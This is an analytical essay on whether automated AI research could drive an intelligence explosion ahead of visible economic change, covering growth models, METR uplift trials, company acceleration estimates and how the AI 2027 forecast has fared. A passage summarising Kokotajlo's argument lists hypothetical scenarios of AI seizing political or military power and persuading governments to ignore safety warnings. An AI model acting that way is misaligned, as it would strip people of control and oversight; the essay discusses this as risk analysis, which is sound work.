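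If AI is replacing people, the effects should appear early in freelance work of the kind in the Remote Labor Index. Clients would buy at least as many logos and floor plans as before, but human freelancers would work far fewer hours on them and prices would fall toward the cost of computing. If hours fell only a little and freelancers delivered faster, AI would still be assisting them.

Pay in different occupations could provide another sign. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, pay for cognitive work in 2030 is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay for all other work is 34 percent higher, because people are still needed for the tasks that limit output. If electricians' pay rose much faster than office workers' pay, that would suggest AI was replacing office workers and physical work was becoming the bottleneck. If AI progress plateaued, the pay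 gap would stay about the same.

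## Whether AI research could be automated before the wider economy changes

Freelancers' hours and electricians' pay give early warning only if AI takes over ordinary jobs before it becomes transformative. AI companies might automate their own research first. A company can use a new model for research the day it finishes training, without having to persuade customers or obtain a license. If that model speeds up work on its successor, and the successor speeds up research further, AI could improve enormously while most accountants are still using chatbots to draft memos. National output would hardly change until companies widely deployed the improved AI.

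The idea of automating AI research dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician Irving J. Good wrote that "an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*). AI companies now openly pursue this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen (2026). In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI research would be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Both companies benefit if investors believe such forecasts. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research, although it would claim that it could.

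### How the loop would work

AI improves in two ways. Companies can use more computing power, by buying more chips or better ones, or they can improve the software, which includes the model's design, its training methods and its data. New chips need factories, but new software doesn't. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore ask how fast AI could improve if the stock of chips never grew. The loop would go like this:

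1. A company builds AI that can replace any of its researchers who could work remotely.
2. It runs a great many copies. Eth and Davidson expect orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human AI researchers today.
3. The copies find better software, so the same chips can run more copies, or smarter ones.
4. This larger or smarter workforce looks for the next improvement.

Adding so many researchers would speed up progress once. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly the remaining ones got harder to find.

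Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. If *r* is 2, it takes only 1.4 times as much work, so they finish sooner. In general:

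time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Work needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Months taken by the first four doublings | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 3, 6, 12, 24 | 45 |
| 1 | 2 times | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 3, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 | 7.7 |

Progress therefore accelerates only if *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency. If *r* is below 1, the loop continues but keeps slowing down.

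### Whether the condition holds

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run the best image-recognition software at a given level of performance fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Across several fields, they conclude, software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put *r* above 1. In that case, the first AI able to fully automate AI research might lead to far more capable AI within months.

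There are good reasons to doubt this estimate. Researchers also got far more computing power for their experiments over the same years, so attributing all the progress to the researchers makes *r* look higher than it is. There is also less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests, because Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues as the original paper.

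Past data may also be a poor guide to what happens when the number of researchers suddenly jumps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard models are implausible in assuming that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion, however many there already are. A thousand AI researchers could probably divide up the work usefully, but with a billion, half might mostly repeat what the others were doing. The essay still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring *r*, the return to research, outside steady growth among the tasks that remain, so nobody has yet measured it under the conditions that matter most here.

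### How much AI research shortens the transition

Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy allows other changes to happen before AI has fully automated research. It combines software and chips into "effective compute", so doubling software efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible.

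Davidson built up the three-year estimate for this transition in stages:

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple calculation | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more of the obstacles | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Median over many combinations of assumptions | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

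Most of the reduction comes from AI that partly automates research and the economy, which shortens the transition from 12 years to five. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work removes only about one more year. The results vary widely, with the transition taking less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth.

The three-year figure refers to what AI *could* readily do, because the model leaves out delays between developing AI and deploying it. At the start of the transition, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. If firms took four years to do so, the transition would end before most of that extra output appeared.

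Davidson nevertheless used economic evidence to judge how far away the transition was. In 2023, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and Davidson took this as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. The skeptics reason similarly, but Davidson thinks AI could cover the remaining distance quickly, so a small market today is weak evidence about the distant future and only moderate evidence about the next few years.

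### Feedback from the rest of the economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several kinds of research in which progress in one speeds up the others. Better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if this technological and economic feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Software research could therefore contribute to an explosion even if it fell somewhat short of sustaining the acceleration by itself.

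A simple simulation based on trends in AI fully automates software research but only 5 percent of other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which its growth becomes infinite, within six years. In a real economy, something would stop growth before that point. At the start of those six years, an economy with so little automation outside software could look quite ordinary in the productivity statistics.

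The six-year figure is better read as an illustration than a forecast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists estimating the condition with economic feedback as future work. The economic loop works by raising output, so unlike the software loop, it must eventually show up in the statistics.

### Kokotajlo's argument about the order of events

Kokotajlo's comparison with European conquest is part of a broader argument from 2020 that the most important events might come before growth accelerates, whether or not AI research is automated first. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* is mainly about a "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI. Growth would accelerate some time after AI gained the abilities that cause it. The point of no return might require different abilities, and would also come some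 time after AI gained them. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together, and thinks anyone who does should explain why.

Most of the essay's scenarios need only a few powerful systems rather than an economy full of them:

- AI takes political or military power. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run might be able to do this, although it would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.
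- AI, or a company using it, persuades governments to ignore warnings about its safety, which could be much easier than speeding up the world economy.
- AI-driven persuasion damages public debate so badly that society can no longer deal with the risks.
- Somebody uses AI to cause a catastrophe, which may be quicker than building the factories that faster growth requires.
- Research tools improve so fast that much more powerful ones exist before the first have had time to raise growth.

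The last of these is the research-first route. In one version, companies have invented useful robots and self-driving cars but need several years to deploy them. By the time they do, AI research has accelerated so much that annual world economic growth goes from 3 percent to 300 percent "without stopping at 30%." Even then, people would have had plenty of warning from the profits of weaker AI and the obvious progress in research, though not from GDP.

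Kokotajlo admits that these arguments aren't conclusive. The point of no return could come just as growth accelerates, or years later, and Christiano's more gradual scenarios are also plausible. The list therefore shows that the precursor and visibility premises could fail, but not that they probably will. It is easy to think of ways for one event to come before another, and the essay doesn't estimate how likely its examples are.

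Some people had told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2032 should give nearly the same chance to world growth of 8 percent a year by 2025. World growth came nowhere near 8 percent in 2025, but Kokotajlo had rejected the inference five years earlier, so it would be unfair to call his argument an excuse for a failed prediction.

### The case for broad automation first

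*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* describes the usual expectation as an "intelligence explosion" followed by an "industrial explosion". It discusses an Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, in which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that this order is probably wrong.

Erdil and Barnett argue that the greatest gains should come from automating ordinary work rather than research. American labor productivity has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1988. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded research, and Erdil and Barnett double that figure to include public research. Research then accounts for only about a fifth of the growth, while increases in capital account for around half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.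 Erdil and Barnett agree that AI used only for research would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

This is a good argument about where most of AI's value will eventually come from, but it doesn't settle which work will be automated first. An AI company doesn't choose its first project based on total national spending on labor. Erdil and Barnett point out that firms capture only part of the value of their research, which weakens the incentive to automate it. This matters less to a company trying to build a better model than its rivals, since it can sell the improved model immediately.

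Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new training method works, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. Erdil and Barnett note that computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends heavily on experiments.

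How much this limits the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between researchers and computing power. Suppose the two start out equally important in a CES production function. If the number of researchers then becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed, research can speed up by at most:

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

The limit is twofold if σ is 0.5, fivefold if it is 0.7 and 512-fold if it is 0.9. If σ is 1 or above, there is no limit. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. But they know of no good estimate for AI research, and a modest error in σ could change the answer completely. By default, they consider such an explosion unlikely, although they had earlier put the odds at about even by assuming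 that research needs only researchers.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips may be able to run ten times as many experiments, so software progress could itself ease the bottleneck. They make the same reply to the objection that each new model takes months to train. But this helps only to the extent that experiments on small models predict how large ones will behave. In practice, companies would also keep adding chips, which makes an explosion more likely than Eth and Davidson's fixed-hardware analysis implies. According to Erdil and Barnett, AI could greatly speed up the supply of chips only if firms used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and such wide use would be much harder to miss.

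### Whether research is easier to automate than other work

Erdil and Barnett also think that AI will master many ordinary jobs before it masters research. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do required abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials or directing long studies. AI that could do all of this could also do many jobs that are more routine, so large parts of the workforce should feel the effects first.

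The example fits medicine much better than AI. AI researchers do most of their work on a computer and don't prepare tissue samples. But managing a long project, coordinating with colleagues and deciding which experiments to run on scarce chips are still difficult, and these skills would be valuable in almost any office. AI research may therefore be easier to automate than medical research but no easier than accounting.

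Early successes could also be misleading. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps somebody pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that AI agents now contribute to frontier research on their own but take only the low-hanging fruit. If a robot picks every apple within its reach in the first hour, the harvest starts very fast, but the remaining apples may take as long as ever because a person still has to climb the ladder.

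Erdil and Barnett add that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. This is evidence of bottlenecks, but by Amdahl's law, research could still speed up greatly once AI removed the last of them.

They conclude that AI's effects will be "diffuse and salient", with several disruptive waves of job automation before growth becomes explosive. If they are right, workers and voters will know that an enormous change is happening years before it is complete.

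### The Anthropic Institute's small effect from innovation

In all three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, faster innovation adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, which seems to support Erdil and Barnett's view.

This is largely because their model assumes the country spends the same share of its output on research with or without AI, so research grows only because the economy does. In the extreme scenario, output and research spending are both about a third higher by 2030. Using published estimates of how hard new ideas are to find, the economists calculate that a permanent increase of this size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent. But that would take decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger. Physical tasks also continue to hold research back.

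We can therefore learn little from the model about the research-first route. In it, new ideas make workers more productive but don't make AI any better at automating their work, so the loop that Eth and Davidson describe can't start. Korinek and colleagues note that their model leaves out important feedback between research and automation and cannot produce an explosive acceleration, so its estimate for innovation is "likely a lower bound." If AI companies do automate their research, the resulting improvements would enter the model through its assumptions about how much AI can do by 2030. The extreme scenario could therefore already include some of the benefit of self-improving AI, counted under automation rather than innovation.

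The result is still useful for thinking about timing. Even a large increase in ordinary research can take decades to have its full effect, so a sudden improvement in AI would not immediately produce many new drugs and materials.

### What this means for the skeptics' argument

If Erdil and Barnett are right that AI research cannot be automated before the wider economy changes, the skeptics' first two premises are much more likely to hold. AI would have to take over a large share of ordinary work before it became transformative, and this should show up in employment and output. Finding no such effect would then be evidence that a transformation is not close, though the strength of that evidence would depend on how quickly firms adopt capable AI.

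If AI research can be automated before the wider economy changes, national productivity might look the same a year before AI becomes transformative as it would 30 years before. A forecaster could then learn very little from the null result. But there could still be signs outside AI companies, because the skills that AI research requires, especially programming, are also worth a lot to other companies, and AI companies have so far sold access to models much like those they use themselves. Customers would see almost nothing only if AI research sped itself up very quickly or AI companies kept their best models to themselves.

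If AI research can be automated before the wider economy changes, it could soon produce something like Cotra's virtual human, but getting the world economy to grow by 30 percent a year would be harder through research alone. In a review of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up this transformation but "may not produce it in isolation." Somebody would still have to build the robots and factories, and output would start to rise as they did, which would give some warning, though it might be short.

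Nobody can yet say with confidence whether transformative AI could arrive by this route. The most important quantities are *r* and σ, and each has plausible values that allow an explosion and others that rule it out. The null result is therefore evidence against an early transformation through broad automation, but hardly any evidence against one that begins inside AI companies. Someone whose short timeline rests entirely on the research-first route can reasonably ignore flat productivity in the wider economy. They can't reasonably ignore flat productivity among AI companies' own researchers, who should be getting more done well before workers such as accountants if the loop is starting.

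## Measured speed-ups in software and AI research

Forecasters usually express how much AI helps programmers and AI researchers as uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 2 means the work goes twice as fast. Since 2025, estimates for technical workers have ranged from below 1, meaning AI slows people down, to about 4. Some of the difference reflects better AI, but a lot of it comes from how people measured uplift.

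### Trials of AI coding tools

The best-known experiment found that AI made programmers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran it in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on.

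The developers had to list the tasks in advance because AI can lead people to write longer code or split their work into more pieces, which makes them look more productive than they are. METR measured time instead:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Developers in the trial took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of almost 40 percent.

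The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and fewer than half had used the AI code editor Cursor before. They also knew their projects very well, which left AI less room to help. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, since the developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points.

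METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

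Both new intervals include zero, so neither result shows that AI made developers faster. But both estimates are imprecise. For the returning developers, the data are consistent with anything from a slight slowdown to an uplift of 1.6.

METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

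A few missing tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will find no effect.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who would otherwise have agreed to work without AI.

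METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true effect is probably larger than its estimates. This is plausible, but the developers' reluctance to give up AI doesn't prove it, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

### What workers report

People report much larger gains in surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

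The speed-up on tasks and the increase in the value of work can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. If a researcher uses AI to build in one hour a data dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand, AI has sped up that task tenfold. But if the dashboard wasn't worth ten hours of work, the researcher has gained less than nine hours. Value is the better measure of how much AI speeds up research, but it is harder to estimate.

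Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part.

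The most striking figures come from Anthropic's staff surveys. In one, 16 employees estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 made them between 1.3 and 8 times as productive, with an average of about 2.5. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of 4 for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. METR describes this survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged the staff survey in it to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the question.

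In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that the meaning of "4x" is unclear. It could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Or it could mean that this week's tasks would take four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim because people would choose different tasks without it. Greenblatt guessed that uplift in the first sense was about 1.55x, but said that a true 4x would cut the expected wait for fully automated coding from four years to 1.3.

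The trials measured time directly, but they tested older AI, and the second one missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. The surveys cover newer AI but rely on people's estimates, which have been inaccurate before. By the spring of 2026, the true uplift for programmers at AI companies was therefore probably well above the 1.04 to 1.22 in METR's second trial and below the 4 in Anthropic's survey. We can't tell from this evidence whether it was closer to 1.5 or 3.

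### Code and completed tasks inside AI companies

Company records avoid some of these problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates what this implies for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

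researcher uplift = (increase in code)^0.5 = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly changes if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is anywhere from 0.5 to 2, and researchers' uplift is nearly 3 at both ends of that range. At 0.5, people respond to faster coding by spending more of their time on other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for the amount of code to rise eightfold. At 2, people spend more time coding, so AI needs to have made it only about five times as fast.

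The eightfold increase is the weaker part of the calculation. AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose, and it lets people write code that is barely useful. In METR's first trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and researcher uplift falls to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

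OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

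These are real tasks, so they are more informative than most tests. But researchers choose what to hand over, so the success rate depends on their choices as well as on the AI. The figures understate progress if researchers give agents harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows that people had to step in to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

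By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. An agent can spend a day on something useless or on work that a person has to redo, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI had quadrupled its research workforce.

### Extrapolating to full automation of coding

The AI Futures Project prefers to predict full automation of coding from coding uplift rather than revenue. Its simplest method extrapolates uplift minus one, which measures how much AI adds, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. If uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.2, AI's contribution has doubled, even though programmers are only 9 percent faster than before.

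Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is about 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that uplift will be about 20 when AI can fully automate coding. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

months needed = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

Kokotajlo made these estimates for the group's forecast for the second quarter of 2026. Counted from the end of June, they imply that AI would fully automate coding in about April 2028. If uplift is still 2 in December 2026, the date would move to September 2028.

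The table shows how many months it would take under other assumptions. The lowest starting uplift, 1.04, is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound and matches METR's result for new developers. The highest is from Anthropic's survey.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 89 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 27 |

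The uplift required for full automation affects its timing much less. If the requirement were 40 instead of 20, full automation would come only about five months later.

The most important assumption is that uplift minus one will keep doubling at the same rate, and even the present rate is uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Adjusting for Mythos Preview being unusually capable for its release date lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

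Kokotajlo recognizes that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this would distort the trend only if they were exaggerating more over time. Whether he is right depends on how they exaggerate. In METR's first trial, developers believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's employees always overstated theirs by the same factor, true uplift would have risen from 0.84 to about 2.7. Uplift minus one would then have started below zero, so it would have no doubling time.

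The trend could also stall before uplift reaches 20. If AI couldn't help with a tenth of coding work, Amdahl's law would cap uplift at 10. Uplift might double on schedule for another year, then level off because people still have to review the code. But the full version of the group's model assumes that AI will eventually master every coding task, so uplift grows faster as AI approaches full automation. The simple extrapolation could therefore also be too slow.

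### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster research

Researchers also have to decide what to test, wait for experiments to run and interpret the results. Greenblatt estimates how much the pace of AI progress depends on their productivity:

pace of software research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better software and one-third to larger training runs. The table combines this split with Kwa's assumption that coding used to take half of researchers' time. Its figures are for a scenario in which computing power stays fixed and AI helps only with coding.

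| Coding uplift | Researcher uplift | Pace of software research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Even if AI made coding 20 times as fast, AI progress wouldn't quite double. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the researcher exponent. Over that range, the same coding speed-up would make AI progress 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. AI good enough to automate coding would probably help with other parts of research too, so the real effect could be larger.

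OpenAI's records show little sign of AI taking over decisions, though. High-level planning was a minimal share of its agents' output in August. OpenAI expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

Most tests of AI's research ability also use problems whose answers are easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt to test research where checking is harder. Agents tried to answer the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, using thousands of dollars' worth of access to AI models. They had to choose promising hypotheses and abandon bad ones themselves. Kapoor and colleagues' expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

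### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

A more direct approach is to check whether AI companies' models are improving faster than they used to. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

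The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index that the AI Futures Project uses in its revenue forecast. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

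Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's public statements were also less alarming than its private ones. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2x and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher.

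METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with the lower estimates of uplift. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would require AI to make researchers about four times as productive. Earlier in the year, Kwa estimated 2.5 times and Greenblatt 1.55. Either AI's effect on productivity has grown very quickly since then, or AI speeds up progress in ways the formula misses, or the index exaggerates the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

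OpenAI's November figures give some support to the lower estimates. The forum commenter Grendel1209 argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI should be speeding up by a similar amount. Its researchers' use of AI has risen about tenfold since July and they are producing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost leveled off. We would expect this if computing power were the bottleneck, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers may be running larger or better-chosen experiments.

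Still, even a 1.3-fold acceleration would mean that the null result in national productivity doesn't extend to AI research. It wouldn't show that AI research has begun to accelerate itself, because a very good new tool could also double the pace once without causing any further acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If METR is right, and AI is the cause, a similar assessment in late 2027 should find Anthropic's models improving at considerably more than twice the old pace.

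## What forecasts of early transformative AI predicted for the economy

Flat national productivity is evidence against forecasts of early transformative AI only if the forecasters predicted that productivity would have risen by now. Several of them published detailed forecasts, so this can be checked.

### AI 2027's picture of 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), the most detailed of these forecasts, is a story that describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive by the end of 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American AI developer is ahead.

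By late 2026 in the story, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs are very well paid. The stock market has risen 30 percent that year. OpenBrain's revenue for 2026 is $35 billion, and AI accounts for 2.5 percent of American power capacity.

The main story gives no figure for GDP or productivity before it splits into two endings in October 2027, but its revenue figure implies that the effect in 2026 is small. If OpenBrain's rivals together earn twice as much as it does, then on the assumptions used earlier for real AI revenue (half from American customers, three dollars of output per dollar spent), AI adds about $160 billion to American output, or 0.5 percent. The productivity statistics available in December 2026 could therefore look normal even in this scenario.

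The wider economy changes only after OpenBrain has automated much of its own research. By March 2027 the company has an AI that can do any coding its best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply, but uses it only internally. In July it releases a cheaper version, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. By December, AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Official statistics would give almost no warning of this. The first productivity figures to cover the months after the July release would be those for the third quarter of 2027. If they come out in early November, as this year's did, they would appear about a month before the forecast arrival of superintelligence.

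*AI 2027* therefore predicts roughly the flat productivity that skeptics cite against early transformative AI. The story came out more than a year before the figures did, so this prediction isn't an excuse invented afterward. But flat productivity in 2026 is weak evidence for the story, because people who expect slow change predicted it too.

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they did not claim it would probably arrive by then. They thought the final stage, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at everything, could plausibly go five times faster or slower than in their scenario. They were more confident in the part up to the end of 2026, which mostly extends existing trends, so that part is the fairest to test.

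### How AI 2027 has done so far

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's group compared the story with what had happened by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace, where 1 means progress exactly as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. These are some of the results:

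| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Month its valuation reached $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, but most other measures were behind. Research uplift was well behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers at the start of the story. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start.

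The group graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how it combined the measures. It chose the lower figure, 65 percent, which gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, which companies had built up mostly on schedule. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was on pace with the group's corrected projection, but at only two-thirds of the pace shown in its original graph, which contained an error.

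In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of this increase may come from dropping older predictions from the comparison, including those about test scores in mid-2025, where AI had fallen well short. If progress continued at 75 percent of the predicted pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

The story's revenue forecast for late 2026 now looks too low. The AI Futures Project restates it as $55 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company, and Anthropic had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. Judging by its accounts, Anthropic's revenue for the calendar year also passed $35 billion around then.

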